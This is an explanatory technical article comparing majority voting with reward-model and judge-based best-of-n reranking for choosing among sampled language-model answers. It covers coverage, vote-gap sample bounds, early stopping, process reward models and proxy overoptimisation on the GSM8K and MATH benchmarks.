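# Majority voting compared with reward-model reranking for choosing among sampled answers

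## Sampling many answers and choosing one

A large language model is a program that continues text, and it can give different replies to the same question. Repeated sampling draws many replies to one question and uses a rule to choose one. This leaves the model's weights unchanged and requires extra computation only when the model answers. The two most common rules in practice are majority voting and best-of-n. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, returns the final answer that appears most often among the samples. Best-of-n, also called reranking, has a model rate each of n samples and returns the one with the highest rating. The model that writes the samples is called the generator, and the model that rates them is called the scorer. The scorer can be a reward model, a trained verifier or a chatbot prompted to act as a judge.

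### Why one question gets many answers

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The sampling software picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. If the software always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), the same question gets the same reply every time, unless small numerical differences in the hardware change it. The software can instead draw each token at random, according to the probabilities.

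Temperature, T, controls how random the choice of each token is. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at T = 1. At T = 0.5 these become roughly 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and as T approaches zero the first token's probability approaches one. Any temperature above zero leaves the less likely tokens some chance of being chosen. Because every later token depends on the earlier ones, a single unusual choice near the start can change the whole solution. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced majority voting under the name "self-consistency" in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They sampled at T = 0.5 for two of their four models and at T = 0.7 for the other two.

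Samples in this literature usually have two parts, a chain of thought and a final answer. One example problem in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) asks how many cookies each person gets if Beth bakes four batches of two dozen and 16 people share them equally. One sample might work out that four times two dozen is eight dozen, that eight dozen is 96, and that 96 divided by 16 is 6, then close with "The answer is 6". The working is the chain of thought and the 6 is the final answer, which a short script can extract by looking for the first number after the closing phrase. A second sample might reach 6 by a different route, multiplying 24 cookies by four. A third might add four and two instead of multiplying them, get six dozen, and end on 4.5.

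Writing out the steps before answering can improve a model's accuracy. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a six-billion-parameter model to output the final answer directly, its accuracy dropped from 20.6% to 5.2%. The benefit depended on the model, though. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, found that the models they tested did worse on competition problems when the models wrote out a solution before answering.

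### Coverage

Let p be the probability that one sample reaches the correct final answer to a given question. The samples are independent, since each draw starts afresh from the question with no access to the others. The chance that all n of them miss is therefore (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, and the chance that at least one hits is

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each sample is independently correct with probability p = 0.3, the chance that all ten samples are wrong is 0.7^10, or about 0.028. Coverage, the chance that at least one sample is correct, is therefore about 97%, compared with 30% for one sample, 51% for two and 83% for five. Drawing more samples always raises coverage unless p is exactly 0 or 1.

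For a whole test set, coverage is the share of questions for which at least one sample is correct, and it climbs more slowly than the formula for a single question would suggest. If one question has p = 0.59 and another has p = 0.01, the average p is 0.3, as before, but ten samples give coverage of nearly 100% on the first and under 10% on the second, for an average of about 55%. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) worked out the general case in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. The failure rate on each question falls exponentially with the number of samples, which they confirmed on 128 competition mathematics problems. But if enough questions have p close to zero, the average over questions can improve only as a power law, which is much slower. After the first few dozen samples, most of the remaining gain comes from questions that the generator almost never gets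 right.

Nobody knows p in advance, so researchers estimate coverage from a finite pool of samples. Plugging the observed success rate into the formula underestimates coverage on average. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) uses a standard correction, which is to draw N samples, count the c correct ones, and compute the fraction of all possible groups of n samples from that pool that contain at least one correct sample. This fraction is one minus the ratio of two binomial coefficients, "N − c choose n" over "N choose n". It is the usual meaning of pass@k in papers on code generation, with k in place of n.

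Coverage can fall if the temperature is too near zero, which makes the samples nearly identical, or if the generator is trained too long on the same problems. Cobbe and colleagues trained a generator for 100 passes over its training set. Its accuracy with one guess kept rising slowly, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 guesses fell sharply. They attributed the drop to overconfidence, with the generator's probability concentrated on a few solutions, and therefore stopped training their generators after two passes.

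Coverage is the upper limit on the accuracy of any selection rule. In the example with p = 0.3, picking one of the ten samples at random gives a correct answer 30% of the time, the same as drawing a single sample. A better rule can raise this to at most 97%. Brown and colleagues therefore distinguish coverage from what they call precision, the ability to identify the correct samples among those generated. For some tasks, a tool can identify them. Proof checkers do this for formal proofs, and unit tests do it less reliably for code. On word problems, which have no such tool, Brown and colleagues found that coverage kept rising with more samples after both voting and a reward model had stopped improving.

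High coverage can come from guessing. Random guesses on four-option multiple-choice questions reach 94% coverage after ten tries. Guessing is less of a concern when the answer is an open-ended number. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought that led to correct answers on grade-school problems, and over 90% followed valid steps.

### Counting and scoring

Majority voting needs only the samples. It ignores the chains of thought, groups the final answers and returns the largest group. The method relies on Wang and colleagues' hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning, however varied, tend to reach the same answer more often than mistaken ones do. Suppose ten samples of the cookie problem contain the correct answer, 6, three times, 4.5 twice, and five other wrong answers once each. The 6 wins with three votes because a plurality is enough. But if four of the seven wrong samples had added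 where they should have multiplied, and so answered 4.5, that answer would have won.

A scorer scores each sample separately, so it can pick a correct answer that appears only once among many wrong ones, if it gives that sample the highest score. In the system of Cobbe and colleagues, the scorer was a second language model, trained on solutions labelled right or wrong by their final answers, and it output the probability that a solution was correct. The system drew 100 samples per test question and kept the one with the highest score. *Trust but Verify!* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) surveys some forty later designs, most of which differ in what the scorer learns from and in whether it scores the outcome or each step.

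Reranking requires someone to train or prompt a scorer, which then has to read every sample. Voting needs no scorer, which Wang and colleagues count among its main attractions. A more serious drawback of reranking is that one fluent wrong solution with an inflated score can override nine samples that agree on the right answer, because best-of-n ignores agreement. Voting, however, only works when a program can match answers against each other, as it can with numbers and multiple-choice letters. To use it on essays, someone would first have to define what it means for two essays to agree.

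### Choosing by a proxy

A proxy is an easily measured quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes the typical case. Checking whether a reply is helpful or accurate takes careful human work, so developers train a reward model to predict the human verdict and use its predictions instead. The reward model's rating is then a proxy for the reply's quality. Replies with higher ratings are usually better, but not always.

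The popular form of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart's own version, which the RLHF Book's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* dates to 1984, was that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control.

Best-of-n optimises for the scorer's rating even though nobody trains the generator on it, because the procedure selects replies with higher ratings. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) defines optimising a proxy, whatever the mechanism, as restricting attention to cases where the proxy exceeds some threshold, and optimising harder as raising that threshold. Best-of-n does roughly this. With n = 100, the chosen reply is typically in the top hundredth of what the generator would produce, as ranked by the scorer. OpenAI's analysis puts the strength of this selection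 at roughly the logarithm of n, so each tenfold increase in samples adds about the same amount of optimisation. This is weak compared with training. In settings such as summarisation, OpenAI could typically apply a certain amount of reinforcement learning before true quality began to fall, and best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to optimise as strongly.

Strong selection on a reward model's ratings can do harm because each rating combines true quality with an error. The highest-rated of many samples is likely to be good, but its rating is also likely to be too high, and the largest error in a sample's favour grows with the number of samples. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of rational agents, illustrates this with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height correlates with ability, but the tallest candidates will on average be less able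 than their height suggests. Errors can also be systematic. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the hypothetical example of a reward model that has learned to favour long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting on its ratings produces longer answers that are no more informative.

In these examples, the extra selection neither improves nor worsens the chosen answers. Whether it can make them worse, which researchers call overoptimisation, depends on the scorer's errors among the top-ranked answers. *Embedded Agency* notes that a proxy may show no sign of failing under weak selection and then fail under strong selection, so a scorer that seems reliable for choosing among four samples may not be reliable for choosing among four thousand.

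An answer's frequency among the samples is also only a proxy for its correctness, so voting is not automatically exempt from Goodhart's law. Any advantage voting has must come from how it uses the samples.

### The two standard test sets

Most comparisons of the two rules use two collections of math problems, GSM8K and MATH. GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues released in 2021, has 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. MATH, which Hendrycks and colleagues released the same year, has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, graded into five levels of difficulty. Each MATH problem has a single final answer that a program can check.

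Neither answer key is perfect. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that under 2% of GSM8K problems are seriously flawed, though one of the three examples in their own paper appears to be among them. In that problem, six people drink a total of 22 sodas (9 + 8 + 5) out of 36, but the printed solution adds an extra 3 and concludes that 11 are left instead of 14.

GSM8K and MATH were both hard when they appeared. Hendrycks and colleagues found that models scored between 3.0% and 6.9% on MATH, and extrapolated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40% through size alone. Current frontier models have largely solved both sets. GPT-5 scores 99.4% on MATH-500, a subset of 500 MATH problems, according to Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark*, and Vals AI has retired the test because scores had saturated (*MATH 500*, 2026). *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranks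 GSM8K 140th of 158 benchmarks by how much they still reveal about new models. Leaked test questions cannot explain all of this improvement, since accuracy on newly released competition problems had also reached about 97% by December 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

If a generator is right 97% of the time on nearly every question, a selection rule can hardly improve its accuracy. Experiments are more informative when p is middling, which on these two sets means using older or smaller generators. Their scores are good evidence about mechanisms, such as how an extra hundred samples affects majority voting or choosing the top-rated answer, but poor evidence of how well the best current systems do mathematics.

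Three questions about majority voting and reward-model reranking remain. Which gains more as the number of samples grows? At what number of samples, or amount of compute, does one overtake the other? Is voting more robust as pressure on the proxy increases, or does it fail in ways that are harder to see?

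## How majority voting picks an answer, and what it converges to

### From samples to a winner

Wang and colleagues illustrate majority voting with a cyclist who makes two stops on a 60-mile trip, one after 20 miles and the other 15 miles before the end. The problem is to find the distance between the stops. Under greedy decoding, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model subtracted 20 from 60, left out the last 15 miles, and answered 40. One sampled solution computed 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, which also gives 25. Voting over such samples corrects the greedy answer to 25.

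Before counting votes, a program has to merge answers that mean the same thing. This is trivial for whole numbers, but in algebra it can decide the result. For example, 1/√3 and √3/3 are equal, but a program that compares them character by character treats them as different answers. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) used the computer-algebra library SymPy to match such forms when grading answers from their mathematics model, Minerva. Voting needs the same kind of matching. Suppose 40% of samples reach the correct answer and 25% reach the most popular wrong one. If the correct samples are split evenly between two forms that the program doesn't merge, each form gets 20% of the vote and the wrong answer wins.

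In symbols, if aᵢ is the final answer of sample i, voting returns the answer a that maximises

votes(a) = Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a),

where 1(…) equals one if the statement in brackets is true and zero if it is false.

### Adding up the reasoning paths

The chain of thought does not appear in this formula, but it does affect the count. A generator gives some probability p(r, a) to writing the chain of thought r and then the answer a. The total probability of the answer is the sum over every chain that could lead to it:

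p(a) = Σᵣ p(r, a).

The probability of an answer a, written p(a), is the sum of the probabilities of all the reasoning chains r that end in a. Statisticians call this marginalising over r. There are too many possible chains to compute the sum directly, but sampling can estimate it. Each draw picks a chain in proportion to its probability, so the share of samples that end in a estimates p(a).

The most probable chain of thought may not lead to the most probable answer. Suppose one chain has a probability of 5% and leads to a wrong answer, while a hundred other chains, each with a probability of 0.4%, lead to the right one. A search for the most probable chain returns the wrong answer, but voting can find the right one because its total probability is 40%.

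Wang and colleagues also tested weighting each vote by the probability the language model assigned to that sample. With PaLM-540B on GSM8K, counting votes equally gave 74.4% accuracy, while weighting them by the raw probability of the whole text gave 59.9%. One likely reason is that sampling already draws probable samples more often, so the weights count their probability twice. Raw probability also shrinks with every extra token, which penalises long solutions.

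To remove the effect of length, the researchers exponentiated the average log probability per token, which gives a typical probability for one token. Summing these length-normalised weights brought accuracy back to 74.1%, no better than counting. The weights were nearly equal across samples, so the weighted sum was almost a plain count. Wang and colleagues concluded that the generator's probabilities do not distinguish well between correct and wrong solutions, and that this explains why earlier researchers had trained separate models to rank solutions. When they averaged the normalised weights for each answer instead of summing them, which discards the counts, accuracy fell to 22.1%.

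### The original experiments

The 2022 experiments covered four language models, one of them (GPT-3) in two versions. For each question, the researchers sampled 40 solutions and took a majority vote on the answer. They repeated this ten times and averaged the results. The baseline was one greedy solution from the same prompt. The results on GSM8K were as follows.

| Generator | One greedy solution | Vote over 40 samples |
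|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-3, code-davinci-001 | 14.6% | 23.4% |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1% | 27.7% |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| GPT-3, code-davinci-002 | 60.1% | 78.0% |

Majority voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy by 17.9 percentage points with no further training, and raised the accuracy of UL2-20B, the smallest of the models, by 3.2 points. Voting cannot make up for a generator that rarely solves a problem, because the correct answer then seldom gets enough votes to win.

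The samples also have to differ from one another. Beam search, which keeps the most probable partial texts at each step instead of sampling randomly, tends to produce close variants. Wang and colleagues compared the two methods using UL2-20B on AQuA, a set of algebra questions. Voting over ten beam-search outputs gave 21.2% accuracy, compared with 25.3% for voting over ten random samples. Returning only the top beam-search output gave 23.6% with one beam and 16.1% with ten.

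### The modal answer

Two invented questions show what majority voting converges to as the number of samples grows. On Question A, the generator gives the correct answer in 40% of samples and three wrong answers in 25%, 20% and 15%. On Question B, it gives the correct answer in 30% of samples and one particular wrong answer in 45%. The remaining 25% are spread across many rare answers.

A generator's modal answer is the one it gives most often. On Question A the modal answer is correct, even though most samples are wrong, while on Question B it is wrong. By the law of large numbers, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability under the generator as n grows, so the modal answer almost certainly wins when n is large. Voting therefore becomes almost always right on Question A and almost always wrong on Question B.

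Voting changes accuracy only slightly at small n. If ties break at random, three samples raise accuracy on Question A from 40% to about 45% and leave it at about 30% on Question B. Ten samples on Question B still give about 29%. By 100 samples, voting is right about 97% of the time on Question A and about 4% of the time on Question B. Coverage on Question B rises with n and is already about 97% at ten samples, but voting usually does not select the correct answer.

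Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, proved how fast each of these limits arrives. Let p₁ be the probability of the correct answer and pₖ the probability of wrong answer k. If the correct answer is the modal one, then

P(vote is right) ≥ 1 − Σₖ e^(−n(√p₁ − √pₖ)²).

If some wrong answer k is more probable than the correct one, then

P(vote is right) ≤ e^(−n(√pₖ − √p₁)²).

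As n grows, the chance that voting picks anything other than the model's most probable answer shrinks exponentially, whether that answer is right or wrong. By the formula, accuracy on Question A is at least 95% with 174 samples. Accuracy on Question B is at most 22% with 100 samples and at most 1% with 300. These are worst-case bounds, so the 22% limit is well above the 4% accuracy that voting actually achieves.

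More varied samples do not necessarily improve majority voting. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, varied the prompt from one sample to the next, for example by inserting different ideas for solving the problem. This raised coverage on mathematics, reasoning and coding tasks, but with majority voting on MATH, it gave no consistent improvement over repeating one prompt. A new prompt can produce a correct answer that the generator almost never gave before, but one or two extra votes will not make that answer the most common, and the added variety can also make a correct answer lose its lead.

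### Why a narrow lead needs so many samples

The vote gap, written Δ, is the probability of the correct answer minus the probability of the most likely wrong answer. It is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 on Question A and 0.30 − 0.45 = −0.15 on Question B. With enough samples, majority voting picks the correct answer if Δ is positive and the most likely wrong answer if Δ is negative. The size of Δ determines how many samples that takes.

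On Question A, each sample adds one to the correct answer's lead over its closest rival with probability 0.40, subtracts one with probability 0.25, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. After n samples, the expected lead is nΔ and its standard deviation is √(n(p₁ + p₂ − Δ²)), or about 0.79√n, where p₂ is the rival's probability. Because the expected lead grows in proportion to n and the noise only in proportion to √n, the ratio of lead to noise grows as Δ√n. Keeping that ratio high enough for the desired reliability therefore requires n to grow as 1/Δ², so halving Δ quadruples the number of samples needed.

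Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, turned this argument into a guarantee. If the correct answer is modal, then

n ≥ 2 ln(1/δ) / Δ²

samples are enough for voting to be right with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95% reliability on Question A, δ is 0.05 and the formula gives 267 samples. The group also proved that the square is unavoidable: with 1/Δ² samples or fewer, there are questions on which voting still fails with a probability that does not shrink as the gap narrows. A perfect scorer would need only on the order of 1/Δ samples, because best-of-n then has to draw the correct answer just once.

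The guarantee is conservative because it holds for any set of probabilities with the given gap. A normal approximation can instead use the actual probabilities on Question A. For the correct answer to have a 95% chance of getting more votes than the runner-up, its expected lead must be 1.645 standard deviations above zero, which takes about 76 samples. Allowing for the two less popular wrong answers raises the total to about 80. The number of samples needed still grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap. If the correct answer's share dropped to 35% and the runner-up's rose to 30%, the gap would be 0.05 and the same reliability would take about 700 samples.

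### Why benchmark curves flatten, and sometimes turn down

A benchmark score averages accuracy over many questions, whose vote gaps differ in size and sign. As the number of samples n grows, accuracy on each question approaches one if its gap is positive and zero if it is negative. The overall score therefore approaches the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is correct.

Accuracy changes most in the first few dozen votes, which are enough to settle questions with wide gaps. A question's gap is the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most likely wrong answer. After n samples, the undecided questions are mainly those with gaps narrower than roughly 1/√n in either direction. Their number shrinks as n grows, and if their gaps are negative about as often as positive, the gains and losses largely cancel. Accuracy then levels off even though the voted answers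 to individual questions are still changing.

Minerva's results fit this account. Lewkowycz and colleagues found that voting reached 97% of its large-sample accuracy after 16 samples on GSM8K and after 64 on MATH, while coverage kept rising. They explain that voting only requires finding the most common answer, which takes a moderate number of samples, whereas coverage also improves when a rare correct answer appears. With 64 samples per problem, voting raised the largest Minerva model's accuracy on MATH from 33.6% to 50.3%. For about half of the problems, the answer the model was most likely to give was probably wrong, and voting over more samples could not have corrected it.

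More samples can also lower accuracy. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?*, ran GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions and averaged each result over 1,000 runs. In one test set, AVERITEC, the model judged 500 factual claims as supported, refuted, disputed or lacking evidence. Its accuracy rose and then fell as the number of votes increased from 2 to 1,000, because more votes helped on some claims and hurt on others. On one claim, GPT-3.5 chose the correct verdict 67% of the time, so more votes helped. On another, it chose the correct verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time, so more votes made the wrong verdict almost certain to win.

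In the paper's terms, a question is easy if voting gets it right with enough votes, and hard if voting gets it wrong with enough votes. In the conference version, *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, 53% of a set of high-school physics questions were easy and 47% were hard. As the number of votes increased, accuracy rose steadily on the easy questions and fell steadily on the hard ones.

Accuracy on such a mixture peaks when the easy questions at first improve faster than the hard ones deteriorate. Suppose a test has two possible answers per question, and the generator is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the other half. A single sample scores 65.0% on average. With three votes, the easy half rises to 97.2% and the hard half falls to 35.2%, for an average of 66.2%. With five votes, the average drops to 65.4% because the easy half has little left to gain while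 the hard half is still falling, and it approaches 50% as the number of votes grows.

Chen and colleagues worked out the general condition for tests of this kind. Let α be the share of easy questions, p₁ the chance of a correct sample on an easy question, and p₂ the chance on a hard one. Accuracy rises and then falls if p₁ + p₂ > 1 and α > 1 − 1/t, where

t = 1 + p₂(1 − p₂)(½ − p₂) / [p₁(1 − p₁)(p₁ − ½)].

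(The printed theorem reverses the inequality for α. The version here follows from the recurrence in its proof.) In the example t is 1.67, so a peak appears whenever more than 40% of the questions are easy. The paper's formula for the best number of votes gives 2.8, and the nearest odd number, three, is the best. Accuracy can instead fall and then rise when the success rate is closer to 50% on the easy questions than on the hard ones. Chen and colleagues simulated this with success rates of 65% on easy questions and 10% on hard ones.

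How often this matters outside such examples is less clear. All of the real test sets in the conference version are multiple-choice, so there are only a few possible wrong answers, and one of them can easily become the most common answer. Wrong answers to an open-ended arithmetic problem can vary more. Wang and colleagues plotted LaMDA-137B's accuracy on arithmetic and commonsense tasks, and it kept rising up to 40 samples, although five or ten samples usually brought most of the gain.

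### Stopping early

Drawing a fixed number of samples wastes computation on questions where the first few votes already make the winner clear. The safest way to save some of it is to stop when the remaining votes can no longer change the winner. *EMS* (2026) applies this rule to votes among several AI agents. The rule always picks the same answer as the full vote, but the savings are limited, since even a unanimous vote of 40 can't stop before the 21st.

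Accepting a small risk of choosing the less common answer saves many more samples. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called Adaptive-Consistency, which checks after every sample how secure the leading answer is. It uses only the number of votes for the leader, v₁, and the runner-up, v₂. The method starts by treating every possible split between the two answers as equally likely, so after the votes, the leader's true share of the two follows a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution, a standard curve for an unknown proportion. The area under the curve to the right of one half is the estimated probability that the leader is the more common answer, and sampling stops once this exceeds 95%.

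Three unanimous votes give 93.8%, just short of what is needed to stop sampling, and four give 96.9%, which is enough. With one vote against it, the leading answer needs six votes instead of four. A nine-to-one lead gives 99.4%, while a four-to-four tie gives 50%, so sampling continues. Most of the computation therefore goes to questions where the vote is close.

Aggarwal and colleagues tested the rule with three language models on 17 sets of reasoning and coding problems. On the reasoning problems, they compared it with a fixed vote over 40 samples. Across all the tests, the rule needed on average 3.3 times fewer samples, and at most 7.9 times fewer, with an average loss in accuracy of less than 0.1%. The reduction depended on how consistent the generator's answers were. GPT-3.5 needed about 10 samples per question on average, and the weaker Vicuna-13B about 22.

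*Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) still uses the same test, alongside a second check that stops sampling when solutions written in words and solutions written as programs agree. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) briefly reviews other stopping rules. One stops when every answer in a recent window is the same, and another also considers the generator's token probabilities. A third shares a single budget across a batch of questions and gives more samples to the uncertain ones.

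Checking after every sample gives a lucky streak more chances to trigger a stop, so a 95% threshold at each check does not guarantee 95% reliability overall. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BARS*, designed a rule with a threshold that remains valid however many times it is checked. The rule can also decline to answer when the budget looks too small to identify a winner. In their language-model experiments, the 16 samples available per question were too few to reach the guaranteed threshold, so they used a looser one without a guarantee. On GSM8K, the rule with this looser threshold used 22.3% fewer samples than a fixed vote over eight, but it declined to answer 18.8% of the questions.

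No stopping rule avoids the square law on close questions. Liu and colleagues proved that, even with only two possible answers, any rule that reliably identifies the more common one needs on the order of 1/Δ² samples on average. Stopping rules save samples on questions with wide gaps, but a wide gap can favour a wrong answer. As Liu and colleagues point out, their guarantees cover only which answer is most common, not whether it is correct. On Question B, a stopping rule mostly reaches the wrong answer with fewer samples.

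## How a reward model or judge picks an answer

On Question B, majority voting picks the wrong answer because it counts final answers and ignores the working behind them. A scorer reads the working, so it can in principle pick a correct answer that the generator rarely gives. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme example, in which a generator built on GPT-4 had to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, which equals −√3. Only 0.1% of its solutions reached that answer, about two of the 1,860 sampled, yet the scorer rated one of them highest. Majority voting could have picked −√3 with two votes only if hardly any wrong answer appeared more than once. The researchers chose this example to show the scorer at its best, and they also published cases in which it failed.

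### Outcome reward models

An outcome reward model learns only from whether each solution's final answer is correct. Cobbe and colleagues trained theirs on 100 sampled solutions to each GSM8K training problem. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual training loss as −log r for a correct solution and −log(1 − r) for a wrong one, where r is the predicted probability that the solution is correct. The loss for giving a wrong solution 0.99 is therefore about five times the loss for giving it 0.6.

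Cobbe and colleagues preferred a scorer that outputs a probability after every token, although every token in a solution has the same label. A version that rated only the finished solution learned faster at first but soon overfitted. The researchers suspect that rating every token encourages the model to assess the reasoning instead of memorising correct answers. Lightman and colleagues rank solutions by the probability after the last token.

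With labels from an answer key, a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning gets the same label as a sound one, and the label on a wrong solution doesn't show where it went wrong. These scorers also may not check the working closely. Cobbe and colleagues found that a large generator with a small scorer did much better than a small generator with a large scorer, which they took as a sign that the scorer may often rely on coarse cues.

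### Process reward models

A process reward model learns from labels on each step of a solution. Lightman and colleagues hired people to read solutions to MATH problems and mark each step as positive, negative or neutral until they reached a negative one. After filtering, they had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Most of these were wrong solutions that the current version of the reward model rated highly, chosen because each contained at least one mistake the model had missed. In a smaller simulated experiment, choosing solutions in roughly this way made labeling about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing them at random.

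To test whether step labels helped, the researchers trained small scorers on identical solutions and changed only the labels. The large process reward model replaced the human labellers. Scorers trained on its step labels chose better answers from 500 samples than scorers trained on a single label per solution, whatever the size of the training set. Single labels from the large model worked better than single labels from the answer key, probably because the large model marked down solutions that reached the right answer by luck.

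Human labels are expensive, so later developers looked for substitutes. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares two. The first uses rollouts, in which a language model finishes the solution eight times from a given step, and the step counts as correct if any attempt reaches the right answer. In the second, a 72-billion-parameter language model checks each step. The team trained one scorer on each kind of label and a third on the human labels from Lightman and colleagues. They then measured the accuracy of each scorer's top-rated answer out of eight, averaged over seven test sets. They also measured how well each scorer located the first wrong step in a solution, using F1, which balances performance on flawed and flawless solutions.

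| Source of step labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | Locating errors (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the scorers in opposite orders, although the differences in best-of-8 accuracy are small. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues explain that best-of-n gives full credit for a right answer with faulty reasoning, so a scorer that correctly marks such solutions down can lose accuracy. Most process reward models rarely detect the faulty step in these solutions. Nine of the models the team tested found it between 3.8% and 38.2% of the time on average. The team's own final models, trained only on solutions where the rollouts and the language model agreed on where the error was, reached 53.9% and 58.1%.

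Reasoning can also be scored outside mathematics. In a pilot study, *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) graded a small model's reasoning on the American law-school admission test against the official explanations of each answer choice. The same model then learned to predict these grades and used its predictions to choose among five solutions. The scorer in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) takes only the reasoning as input, not the final response, so it does not use the answers that majority voting counts.

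### Turning step scores into one score

Best-of-n needs one score per solution, but a process reward model gives one per step. Common ways to get a single score are to multiply the step scores, take their minimum, or use the last one. Suppose one solution has three steps, scored 0.95, 0.70 and 0.98, and another has six steps, each scored 0.92. The short solution has the higher product (about 0.65 to 0.61), despite its doubtful second step, and the higher last score (0.98 to 0.92). The long solution has the higher minimum (0.92 to 0.70).

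Human labellers stop at the first mistake, so a model trained on their labels estimates the probability that each step is correct given that the earlier steps were. The product of these scores estimates the probability that the whole solution is correct. Lightman and colleagues note that the product slightly penalises long solutions. In their tests on 500 MATH problems, using the product or the minimum made little difference. The product reached 78.2% and the minimum 77.6% when neutral steps counted as positive, compared with 77.4% and 77.8% when they counted as negative.

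Scorers trained on rollouts instead estimate the chance of eventually reaching the right answer from a given point. Their successive scores largely repeat the same information, so multiplying them counts it several times. The last score already covers the complete solution. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that the last score worked best for these scorers, while the product and the minimum worked better for those trained on labels from people or a language model.

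Using the last step's score makes a process reward model behave much like an outcome reward model. Some process reward models tend to behave this way whichever formula combines the step scores. In four of the publicly available models that the team examined, the final step, where the answer usually appears, had the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions.

### Judges that reason before rating

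A judge is a language model that writes an assessment before it gives a score, whereas the reward models described so far output only a number. Developers can prompt an existing chatbot to act as a judge, but Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues found that such judges typically do worse on reasoning problems than trained scorers, so they trained a judge. It works through the solution step by step and then answers "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?". The score is the probability that the model assigns to the word "Yes".

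The judge's reasoning can be wrong, so the researchers sampled 32 assessments of each solution and averaged the probabilities. They call this majority voting, though it does not count verdicts. The repeated assessments multiply the computation needed for scoring. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reduces this computation with a scorer that gives an immediate verdict and writes out its reasoning only when its confidence is low.

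Training a judge requires example assessments. A language model can write them, and an answer key can filter out those with the wrong verdict, but a guessed verdict passes this filter half the time. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues therefore showed the model a correct solution alongside the one under review, which made errors easier to point out. They removed the correct solution from the judge's training input because the judge would not have one when in use.

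In one GSM8K problem, Tim cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to three streaming services. Netflix costs $10, and Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 each, with 20% off for the pair. One solution charged $8 for the pair instead of $16, so it concluded that Tim saves $42 instead of $34. An ordinary outcome reward model gave this solution 0.999. The judge calculated the price of the pair, found the error, and gave an average score of 0.0015. For a solution with an algebra error on a harder MATH problem, the reward model gave 0.827 and the judge gave 0.438. The judge's score was just below one half, but it could still be the highest in a small batch of samples. Both scorers were trained only on grade-school problems.

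### How many samples a perfect scorer needs

A perfect scorer would rate every correct solution above every wrong one, so best-of-n accuracy would equal coverage, 1 − (1 − p)^n. It would reach 95% with six samples on Question A, where p is 0.40, and with nine on Question B, where p is 0.30. Voting needs about 80 samples to reach 95% on Question A and never reaches it on Question B.

To compare the two rules in general, Huang and colleagues expressed both requirements in terms of the vote gap Δ. They proved that if the correct answer is modal,

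n ≥ 2 ln(1/δ) / Δ

samples are enough for best-of-n to be right with probability at least 1 − δ. Voting needs on the order of 1/Δ². The proof for best-of-n takes two steps. The correct answer's probability is Δ plus the runner-up's probability, so it is at least Δ. All n samples therefore miss with probability at most (1 − Δ)^n, which is less than e^(−nΔ) and shrinks below δ once n is a modest multiple of 1/Δ.

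For Question A, the formula gives 40 samples when six would be enough, mainly because it uses the gap, Δ = 0.15, in place of the larger p = 0.40. The number of samples a perfect scorer needs depends only on p. If the shares on Question A were 35% and 30%, narrowing the gap to 0.05, voting would need about 700 samples instead of about 80, but a perfect scorer would need only seven instead of six.

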